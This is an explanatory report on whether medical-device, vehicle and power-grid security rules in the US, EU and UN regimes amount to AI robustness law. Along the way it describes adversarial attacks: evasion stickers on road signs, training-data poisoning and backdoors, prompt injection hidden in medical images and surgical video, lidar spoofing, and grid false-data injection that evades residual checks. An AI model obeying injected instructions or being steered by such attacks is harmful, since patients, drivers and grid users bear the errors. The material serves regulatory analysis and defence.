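# Sector Cybersecurity Rules as AI Robustness Law: Medical Devices, Vehicles and Power Grids

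## Attacks on machine learning, and how security rules gain legal force

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Such models analyse medical scans, recognise road signs and monitor industrial plants for signs of intrusion. An attacker can tamper with a model's inputs or training data, or learn its secrets by sending it queries. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs under attack.

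Security laws for these sectors, including US review of medical devices before sale, United Nations rules for approving vehicles, and North American and European rules for power grids, developed to deal with hacked networks and faulty software. Regulators and manufacturers now interpret these laws, and in some cases extend them, to cover attacks on machine learning models. Whether that makes them AI robustness law depends on what the attacks are and on what gives a security rule legal force.

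### The attack classes

The usual reference on attacks against machine learning is NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The classes below come from its current final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., March 2025). A draft successor with the same title (Hamin et al., 2026) is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions through software tools.

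An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Many such attacks solve an optimisation problem. Given a classifier f, an input x and a wrong label t, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t. With full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack), the attacker can compute which changes push the output furthest towards t. Without that knowledge, the attacker can send queries and observe the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the altered input on the real target, since different models tend to make similar mistakes.

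Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Plant operators often retrain the detectors that monitor industrial control systems, because a plant's normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector accept them as normal and miss a later, real attack. A backdoor is a narrower form of poisoning. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as one chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A tester who never shows the model the patch may see nothing wrong, so ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal a backdoor to a regulator.

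Other attacks take information from the model. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model that a company offers online and uses the answers to build a working copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that the attacker cannot make an exact copy, but one that performs about as well on the same task can be enough to study and use to prepare evasion attacks on the original. Model inversion uses a model to recover information about its training data. From an image classifier, for example, it can produce a picture typical of one class, similar to the training images but not a reproduction of any of them.

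Membership inference only tries to find out whether a given record was in the training set. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. One of the simplest attacks uses the model's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the examples the model has seen. The attacker therefore computes the loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, usually the average loss on training examples.

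Prompt injection is an attack on language models and similar models. These models receive the developer's instructions and outside text through the same channel, so text that should be treated as data can act as an instruction. In an indirect attack, the hostile text comes from a third party. For example, a model that helps with email might read a message with instructions to forward certain emails to the attacker, and follow them. Prompt injection is still mostly a future risk for medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, apparently none of them built on generative AI.

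### Why a model weakness is not an ordinary software flaw

An ordinary software flaw is usually a mistake that someone can find, such as a missing check on the length of an input. An engineer corrects the code, and the manufacturer sends out a patch that removes that flaw.

None of this applies neatly to a model that misreads a road sign with stickers on it. The code correctly multiplies the input by the weights and returns the result. The error is in the relation between inputs and outputs that training produced, and that relation is spread over all the weights, so there is no line of code to correct. Vassilev and colleagues add that organisations may not be able to audit weights for hidden weaknesses the way they can often audit open-source code, so a buyer of a third-party model may have trouble finding a backdoor even with access to all the weights.

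Developers can make a model more robust by retraining it on attacked examples with their correct labels, but this usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs and gives no assurance against other kinds of attack. Published defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks evaded ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another in which attacks broke thirteen defences. The widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has. Some techniques can certify that a prediction will hold under small changes to the input, but they are limited by the size of the change, the size of the model or the computation required.

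*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result on the limits of what a finite set of axioms can prove, to the guardrails around AI models that take prompts. The proof's conclusion, according to NIST's June 2026 account, is that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends continuously searching for weaknesses, updating regularly and preparing to recover quickly, to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Part of the difficulty, in NIST's account, is that human language is open-ended. The result therefore applies less directly to a classifier that takes only chest scans as input.

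Security law can still apply to machine learning models, because it does not require perfection from ordinary software either. In its guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". A regulator can reasonably ask for the same things for a model as for other software, namely reasonable effort and evidence of it.

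The route of the attack is a harder problem, because security engineering mostly guards the ways into a computer, such as passwords, network ports and update servers, but a camera has to accept whatever is in front of it. The person with the stickers doesn't break into anything, and the model receives a genuine image of the road. The FDA lists five security objectives for devices, including those containing AI: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update and patch securely and in good time. If an intruder alters a scan on the hospital's server, integrity has clearly failed. If someone alters the physical scene instead, the output is wrong even though the file is authentic and every access control has worked.

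Ordinary security measures therefore help to different degrees, depending on what the attacker has to control. The entries below draw on the attacker capabilities and mitigations that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What ordinary security measures can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Control of the input, sometimes only of an object in front of a sensor | Little against a physical object; query limits slow down an attacker who is probing the model |
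| Data poisoning | Control of some training data | A fair amount: access controls, records of where data came from, integrity checks |
| Backdoor | Usually some training data, and later an input carrying the trigger | The same measures, if the manufacturer also applies them to data and models from suppliers |
| Model extraction | Queries | Query limits and alerts, which a well-resourced attacker can get around |
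| Inversion and membership inference | Often only queries | Little; the strongest defence, differential privacy, changes how developers train the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, web page or email that the model will read | Limits on what the model may read and do, which contain the damage without preventing the attack |

A rule that doesn't mention AI can cover much of the poisoning problem because it already protects the servers that hold training data, but it may not cover attacks that use stickers at all.

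### How a security rule binds

Legal force comes in degrees, and US medical device law shows the whole ladder.

Security rules have the most legal force when they are set by statute. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, effective March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Among other duties, their manufacturers must maintain processes that provide a reasonable assurance that the device is "cybersecure". Failing to do so is a prohibited act under federal law.

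Regulations, which agencies write under powers given by statute, are also binding. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in its present form since 2 February 2026, governs how manufacturers design and make devices. Much of its content comes from an international standard, ISO 13485, which it incorporates by reference. A private body wrote that standard for voluntary use, but the regulation makes it compulsory for companies selling devices in the United States.

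The third rung is the approval condition, which a product must meet before its maker may sell it. According to the Congressional Research Service, most AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. FDA reviewers consider cybersecurity information as part of that comparison, but they do not judge whether the company complies with the quality regulation. The FDA states explicitly that this is not a requirement for a 510(k) decision, so a duty on the second rung does not automatically become a condition on the third.

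Guidance ranks below these. In it, an agency explains how it reads the law and what it would like to see. Every page of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance carries the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". The document uses "should" for what the agency recommends but does not require, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations.

Recognised consensus standards have the least legal force. These are technical standards that the FDA has listed as ones manufacturers may cite in a submission. Citing one is a convenience and is optional unless a regulation incorporates the standard, as happened with ISO 13485.

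The NIST AI 100-2 taxonomy has no legal force of its own. NIST does not regulate any of these products, and a footnote in the taxonomy disclaims "the force or effect of law". Its definitions can become binding only if a body with legal authority adopts them.

Guidance is optional on paper, but much less so at the point of approval, because the statute is vague. "Reasonable assurance" does not specify which attacks a manufacturer must consider or how much testing is enough. Guidance is more specific, and the reviewer who decides on the file works from it. Suppose that guidance recommends an analysis of tampering with training data, and a company submits a file without one. The reviewer cannot refuse the device for departing from the guidance, but can refuse it on the statutory ground that, without the analysis, the file does not show a reasonable assurance of security. The company may address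 tampering in its own way, but it cannot sell the device until it does. For most companies, following the guidance is the cheapest option.

This argument rests on how the process is built and does not establish how often reviewers hold a file back over a point that appears only in guidance. The pressure to follow guidance works where a product must pass review before sale. It is weaker once the product is on sale, because a penalty then requires a breach of the statute or a regulation. It also cannot extend beyond the scope of the law that the guidance interprets. Finally, an agency can remove guidance, as it can add it, without a legislature. The FDA's February 2026 guidance replaced a version only seven months old, and by its own terms it does not bind the agency either.

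Security rules gain legal force differently for vehicles and power grids. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a certified security process before it can obtain type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before sale. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards are mandatory for the grid companies they cover. They don't regulate the makers of the products those companies buy, so no product reviewer can turn a recommendation into a demand.

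### When a rule counts as robustness law

A rule not written for AI is a de facto robustness law if a product can be refused or recalled, or its maker penalised, because its model is vulnerable to attack. Three conditions must all be met.

The rule's text must cover the attack. A general duty to address foreseeable threats may be broad enough even if it does not name evasion or poisoning, but a regulator must be able to defend that reading. A rule's scope can also exclude a device regardless of its AI. Section 524B applies only to devices that can connect to the internet, so it does not cover a device that cannot, even if an altered image easily fools its model.

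Someone must also check evidence about the attack itself. A manufacturer's statement that it has a security process may not show whether the model withstands a poisoned training set. The checker can be a government reviewer, an independent laboratory or an auditor, but must be able to judge the evidence inadequate.

Finally, failure must have a consequence, such as a refusal, a recall, a fine or an order to fix the product. NIST AI 100-2 describes every attack in this section but meets neither this condition nor the second. A quality regulation has many consequences, but it can fail the second condition if inspectors check only whether procedures exist. The same rule can also meet the conditions for one attack and not for another. Suppose a law requires a manufacturer to protect its training servers, an auditor inspects them, and the company is fined if it leaves them open. That law meets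 all three conditions for one common route to data poisoning, but may meet none of them for a sticker on a road sign.

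## Three views on whether sector rules are becoming AI robustness law

People who apply or lobby over these rules disagree about whether the rules meet the three conditions for a robustness law. Some say sector rules already work as robustness law and are the right place for it, because the reviewers know the product and can refuse to approve it. Sceptics reply that the rules name or imply attacks on models but don't require proof that a product can withstand them, so they have changed little in practice. Others argue that only a cross-sector AI law can impose the same duty on everyone.

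In Europe the argument has centred on an annex to the EU AI Act that lists older product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A laws, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Cars and aircraft fall under Section B, where the duties apply to manufacturers only once the EU writes them into the sector's own law. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to merge Section A into Section B. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not give medical devices this exemption from the direct duties, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes.

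The dispute then moved to a revision of the EU's medical device regulations, which MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade body, calls "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to Section B. According to the German Medical Association (2026), this would exempt devices containing high-risk AI from most of the AI Act. Parliament's health committee approved the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

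The European debate is mostly about AI safeguards in general, of which robustness is one, so much of it addresses adversarial attacks only by implication.

### Sector rules as the right home

Alexander Olbrechts (2026) writes in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, an article for MedTech Europe, that "the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device". A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". Olbrechts wants notified bodies, the organisations that EU governments designate to check products before sale, to assess the AI requirements together with the device's other requirements.

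The argument is partly convincing for robustness. The harm an altered image can do depends on whether a pathologist also looks at the sample, and someone who reviews the whole device can judge that harm better than someone who tests only the model.

DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, makes a related point in its *Q&A* (2026), a reply to its critics. The AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", while device law accepts a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it. This could matter for robustness, because retraining a model on attacked examples usually makes it less accurate on normal ones. A device maker might reasonably prefer a model that reads ordinary scans well to one that resists a rare attack. But DIGITALEUROPE may overstate the conflict. A missed tumour is also a risk, and the quoted phrase does not obviously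 require manufacturers to reduce one risk by raising another.

Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, goes further on vehicles, saying that EU type approval and the UN's technical regulations together mean "all relevant aspects of AI in high-risk applications are already covered", particularly in automated driving and driver assistance.

Other industry bodies in the European debate ask for less. DIGITALEUROPE describes its request as "procedural, not substantive" and says the duties on robustness and data governance would survive a move to Section B. BVMed, which represents German device makers, calls the move a "more coherent structural solution", partly because the EU could then put AI requirements into the device regulation itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that draws on interviews and a focus group, also recommends a more sector-specific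 approach to prevent double regulation. Olbrechts concedes that the transition could leave patients waiting for clear rules, and that not every notified body has the specialists it would need. These groups argue that AI duties belong in device law, which is a weaker claim than that device law already works as robustness law. The European Union accepts, in a recital to the Omnibus, that sector law can in certain cases achieve the same or a higher level of protection.

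The United States offers better evidence that existing rules already cover attacks on models. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, two partners and a regulatory specialist at the law firm Hogan Lovells report "a dramatic increase in the amount of cybersecurity questions from FDA" about AI devices. The questions concern data poisoning, data management and control, and access to personal data. The increase followed the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices and its recognition of CR515, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation that lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices. The lawyers say companies are often surprised because the FDA asks about products that do not connect to the internet and may have only a single USB port. It also asks about products for which it had never requested cybersecurity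 documents.

The pattern fits how guidance gains force when a product needs approval. The questions about unconnected products are notable because some of those products may fall outside section 524B. Still, this is the impression of lawyers who advise on such submissions. They don't count the questions or mention any device that the FDA refused because its model was open to attack.

### A change mostly on paper

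Sceptics can accept that regulators ask about attacks and still doubt that anyone checks the answers. According to Hogan Lovells, a submission for an AI-enabled device should include risk management reports, threat models that address AI, and descriptions of controls against data leakage. The firm says it should also include the results of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it malformed input. A manufacturer could perhaps supply all of this without measuring how often an altered image causes the model to make a mistake.

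Governments have made a similar complaint in vehicle regulation. A forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the UN vehicle regulations. In March 2025 the United Kingdom, also on behalf of Germany, asked the forum to set up a working group on AI. Their proposal, UNECE's *AI* (2025), says that manufacturers are presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions. Approval authorities and their technical services, the organisations that carry out tests for them, "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes".

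Canada, China, the EU, the United States and several other members supported the idea, and the forum agreed to set up the group. The group was to review existing standards and research, draft guidance on best practice and report back. The EU's representative stressed that this work should not prejudge whether binding requirements would follow. A year later, Sweden's representative told the forum that in the longer term it still needed to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

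This is hard to reconcile with Bitkom's view that vehicle rules already cover everything relevant. The rules may well apply to the AI in a car, but two governments that help to write them say that authorities have no criteria for auditing how manufacturers developed it. Their proposal covers AI development in general and does not mention attacks. But an authority that cannot audit how a manufacturer trained a driving model probably cannot tell whether someone poisoned the training data. The two governments were not asking for a cross-sector law either, and warned that such "horizontal" AI regulations "may not suit automotive sector needs".

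Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about power grid security, finds even less in the North American grid rules. In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 post on Energy Central, he points out that almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and "say nothing at all either for or against it".

Alrich sets two conditions for accepting a technology's risks. Users must be able to assess the risks before they deploy the technology, and the supplier must be able to fix a serious problem or at least warn users. Alrich argues that large language models meet neither condition, because the relationships between words that a model learns are too complex for anyone to audit, and a supplier can block one harmful behaviour without knowing whether it will return in a slightly different form. Alrich concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors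 the grid.

The CIP requirements apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, which excludes a model that only advises a human operator. Alrich sees no problem under the standards if an operator follows a language model's advice. The standards therefore also seem not to cover an attacker who manipulates that advice. This gap doesn't trouble Alrich, as long as operators don't follow the model blindly.

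A year earlier, in Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, Alrich had proposed four rules for AI in operational decisions. A model may only advise. It may not take over when a time limit runs out, and it may not object if the human makes no decision. Company policy may not require the human to accept its recommendation. These rules limit the damage a model can do if it is wrong, whether or not an attacker caused the error, but they don't require anyone to test it.

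Alrich's argument is limited evidence about robustness law. A standard that never mentions AI may still cover a model as ordinary software. Alrich also writes mainly about language models, which are much harder to audit than a small detector trained on sensor readings. Finally, Alrich asks for "100% certainty", which security law does not demand of ordinary software.

### One duty for every sector

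Defenders of the AI Act argue that older sector laws cannot replace it. In *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a July letter, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and groups representing doctors, pharmacists and hospitals write that the device regulations "were not designed to regulate AI and do not offer comparable protections". They list accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the safeguards that would no longer apply if the EU removed devices from the Act. Two months earlier, in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), four consumer, digital rights and children's groups rejected the complaint about double regulation, arguing that sector laws cannot duplicate the Act because "there is no equivalence to begin with".

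The most detailed support comes from TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies. Its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 areas of EU product law under Section A and found AI requirements in only one, machinery. The machinery regulation requires, for example, protection against uncontrolled changes while a machine is learning, but this requirement applies only to machines whose behaviour evolves by itself. It does not cover a model that finished its training before sale, which TÜV AI.Lab considers the more important case in practice.

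TÜV AI.Lab favours a single law because the risks come from the technology and are much the same in a medical device, a lift or a toy. The risks it lists include new kinds of cyberattack specific to AI and severe errors after apparently minor changes to the input, the weakness that evasion attacks exploit. However, the count of 11 out of 12 shows only that the laws don't mention AI, and TÜV AI.Lab accepts that the general software and risk management rules for medical devices can still apply to AI systems. The FDA's questions suggest that a regulator can achieve quite a lot with general rules and specific guidance.

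In Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), legal scholars Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu note that EU device law focuses on manufacturers, while the AI Act also regulates "deployers", such as hospitals that use AI. They argue that many risks arise only in use, when staff must know when to trust or question a model. They also warn that under Section B a device would keep its high-risk label, but its safeguards would be left to later legislation, with "no guarantee as to their timing or scope".

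In April 2026, 32 organisations signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in defence of Section A. They included the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, the digital rights network EDRi, TÜV AI.Lab and two associations of testing companies. One of those associations, TÜV-Verband, renewed the warning after the health committee's vote in December. DIGITALEUROPE objects that Section A guarantees the testing industry a stream of compulsory assessments. Its own members also have money at stake, since it estimates the cost of the two overlapping systems at €31 billion over five years.

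The notified bodies for medical devices only partly share this view. Their association, Team-NB (2025), had welcomed the Commission's plan to simplify digital rules. After the Omnibus deal, Team-NB said that keeping devices in Section A did not change what developers must do, since the EU would otherwise have transferred the same requirements into device law. Its main worry is having enough qualified assessors in time.

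### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on six points.

- How practical the attacks are. If attacks seldom work outside a laboratory, a reviewer's questions may be enough, and the lack of a test matters less. Alrich's list of harms from AI includes a fatal car crash and dangerous advice, but no attack on a grid model.
- What the texts require. Bitkom reads general vehicle rules as covering AI, while TÜV AI.Lab thinks that general rules for medical software leave the particular risks of AI unaddressed.
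- What the evidence proves. A threat model shows that a manufacturer has thought about poisoning. Showing that a trained model resists it is harder, and moving the duty from one law to another does not make it easier.
- Whether duties after approval fit models. Security law relies on patches, and Alrich doubts that a supplier can ever definitively fix a language model. DIGITALEUROPE adds that device law and the AI Act use different tests for when a change to a product triggers new duties.
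- What AI law adds. BEUC expects the robustness duty to lapse or weaken if devices leave the Act, while DIGITALEUROPE expects it to survive in device law. Duties on hospitals are a clearer difference, because device law has nothing comparable, according to the scholars writing for Health Action International.
- Speed and coverage. TÜV AI.Lab predicts that writing AI duties into each sector's law would leave a gap of five to ten years at best. DIGITALEUROPE expects a negligible extra delay, because the Commission could act through secondary legislation. It also notes that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices plan to seek designation under the AI Act. Team-NB thinks that designation procedures might begin in early 2027, which it considers probably too late for the August 2028 deadline.

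## How practical the attacks are in clinics, on roads and in power grids

The security rules for devices, vehicles and grids are all risk-based, so they don't require a defence against every conceivable attack. Risk depends on how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. Vehicle manufacturers rate both in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). US device law requires a "reasonable assurance" of security, and the CIP standards concentrate on systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A company that can justify treating an attack as impractical can usually comply without addressing it. A rule that formally covers evasion or poisoning might therefore change nothing about the product.

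Feasibility depends mostly on what the attacker needs. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, covers how much an attacker could learn about the model's design, how easily they could get the training data or similar data, what feedback the model gives its users, and how often the developer retrains it. Many experiments give the attacker a full copy of the model. Their results show that a weakness exists, but they are poor evidence of what someone could do without that copy, using only a printer and tape.

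### Clinics

An attacker may need very little access to poison a medical language model. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, they added medical misinformation written by AI. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models.

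Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker could publish false articles there without breaking into anything. The attacker would still have to get the text past the developer's filters, if any, and could not be sure it would end up in a particular product. Oermann's team also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

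*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a more precise attack that needs far more access. The researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and checked the result on 1,025 of them. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. To do this to a hospital's model, an attacker would have to gain access to the stored weights, or persuade the hospital or its supplier to use an altered copy. Access controls and integrity checks help against both.

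The most detailed medical evidence concerns prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models that interpret both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue samples and photographs of skin. They asked each model to describe an image and added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put this instruction in the written prompt, the image itself or the preceding image, and had no access to the models' internals.

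Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers that the models missed rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faint or tiny text that a doctor might overlook worked about as well as obvious text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models. The researchers tested two defences, prompts that demanded ethical behaviour and a second model that supervised the first. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited, and the ethical prompt cut the attack's success rate against it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

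The models tested were not medical products. Even without an attack, they missed between 17% and 41% of the cancers, which would probably rule them out for diagnosis. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment also couldn't show whether an attacker could make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested errors in both directions in a later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting polyps, bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The table gives each model's average accuracy without an attack, with misleading text in the prompt, and with misleading text visible throughout the video.

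| Model | No attack | Text in the prompt | Text throughout the video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

Brief attacks did less damage. Text that appeared only early in a clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 71%. In a separate test on bleeding, text disguised as information from the surgical equipment reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as undisguised text did. Both Gemini models still gave the right answer at least 90% of the time. False claims that a patient was bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. Each of these bleeding tests used only ten clips.

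How the attacker gets in matters more for a risk rating than these percentages. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely entry point is the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model, especially if the model runs in the cloud. An attacker who can alter video at that point has already defeated the hospital's ordinary security, and encryption and authentication would stop many such attempts. The route that Clusmann and colleagues describe is harder to block, because hospitals often receive scans from outside providers, sometimes on unprotected discs. A hospital can verify that a file has not changed since the provider sent it, but this does not reveal whether someone altered the image earlier.

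By June 2026 the FDA had apparently authorised no device built on generative AI, so most manufacturers of AI devices could reasonably give a low rating for now to prompt injection and to the poisoning of language models with text from the web. The strongest medical results would become much more relevant to the FDA's reviewers if manufacturers started submitting devices built on these models.

### Roads

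Vehicles offer better evidence, because researchers have tested attacks on cars that people can buy. In 2018, researchers tested the well-known stop sign stickers on academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack used altered speed limit signs and required no knowledge of the system's internals.

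One success on one system doesn't show that such attacks work in general, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four car models. They borrowed or rented the cars, which were from the 2023 and 2024 model years and from best-selling brands in the United States. All three attacks, including the 2018 stickers, hide a sign from the car. The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs using two publicly available AI models. One car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and the others recognised one or the other. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, and they tested each three times.

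The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average was 51.6% when attacks designed for one model were used on another. One attack that had worked 89.8% of the time in its original paper fooled none of the four cars. Poor reproduction doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the reproduced attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

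However, the other two combinations worked in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used the 2018 stickers, which had the lowest transfer rate of the three attacks in the original papers, at 18.9%. An average of 6.67% would be a poor basis for rating that car's risk. Attacks published in 2018 and 2019 can reliably defeat its stop-sign reader under the test conditions, and the researchers reported the problem to the manufacturer.

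Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for only one second stayed in the system's memory until the car passed the sign's position, even when the researchers hid the sign for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work the whole time the car could detect it, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once.

Suppose a car has n independent chances to read a sign, and an attack fools the model each time with probability p. The attack hides a real sign with probability pⁿ and makes the car register a false one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 50% and n is 10, hiding works about 0.1% of the time and creating a false sign about 99.9%. Real video frames aren't independent, so the true gap will differ. But when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly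 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the researchers fooled had it. They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their result gives a manufacturer no reason to dismiss false signs, which memory makes more dangerous. They also drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 looks high, because it counts all the sales of five brands although they tested only one model from each of four.

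Misreading a sign also doesn't always cause a crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but didn't change what the vehicle did. The complete driving system also tracks objects over time and plans a route, which can make up for a detector's mistakes. But the same paper cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Tests of a single component can therefore overstate the danger, but a manufacturer can't assume that the rest of the car will always compensate.

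Attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, have also worked outside the laboratory. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes experiments on real ground vehicles in which a hostile laser caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. The attack worked against all three popular localisation algorithms the researchers tried. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses ordinary flat mirrors instead of a laser to make the car detect objects that aren't there or miss ones that are. The researchers confirmed the effect in controlled real-world experiments and showed in an open-source driving system that it could trigger hazardous manoeuvres.

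*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces the several steps between a false reading and a collision. To make a car hit an object that lidar spoofing has hidden, the attacker must keep up the interference almost continuously, and the car must rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors. A car that gives enough weight to its cameras may still see the object. But cameras can be attacked too, and *PHANTOM* (2025) reports a success rate of more than 90% for an attack that uses anamorphic art, images that look right only from a particular angle. Given the results on commercial sign readers, a manufacturer would want to see that figure repeated on its own cars before relying on it.

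### Power grids

False data injection, the classic attack on power grids, doesn't need machine learning. Control centres use state estimation to calculate the condition of the whole grid from imperfect meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed formally how an attacker could corrupt the result without raising an alarm. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version of the attack.

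In a simplified linear model, the meter readings z depend on the grid's state x through a matrix H, which describes how the grid is connected, plus some noise e:

z = Hx + e

The control centre computes an estimate x̂ and checks the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings z and the readings Hx̂ that the estimate predicts. A large residual suggests bad data. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is the error they want to cause, the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), which equals the original residual, z − Hx̂. The false readings are consistent with one another, so the check does not detect them.

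To do this, the attacker must know H and be able to change the right readings. Hoque and colleagues note that this research typically assumes the attacker has complete, up-to-date knowledge of the grid, which is difficult to get in practice. The real equations are also nonlinear, so an attack designed with the simple model may leave traces that a full estimator can detect.

Researchers use machine learning to catch what the residual check misses, but these detectors can also be attacked. Hoque and colleagues trained one on both network traffic and physical measurements. They measured its performance with macro-F1, an average over all the classes in which 1 is a perfect score. The detector scored 0.96 when they mixed the data randomly and 0.88 when they tested it on data collected after the training data. Two attacks designed to fool it reduced the score to 0.67 and 0.34, but both changed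 the detector's inputs in ways that no one could produce on a real grid. When the researchers limited the attacker to physically possible changes on a simulated 14-node grid, they found the same pattern of weakness.

Some attacks succeed because the detector never receives the evidence. On real traffic from a common grid control protocol, a detector that read only the pattern of messages caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disturbed the pattern, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside the messages. Retraining on attacked examples would not fix this, because the altered values are not in the data the detector reads. The operator would have to give it physical measurements as well.

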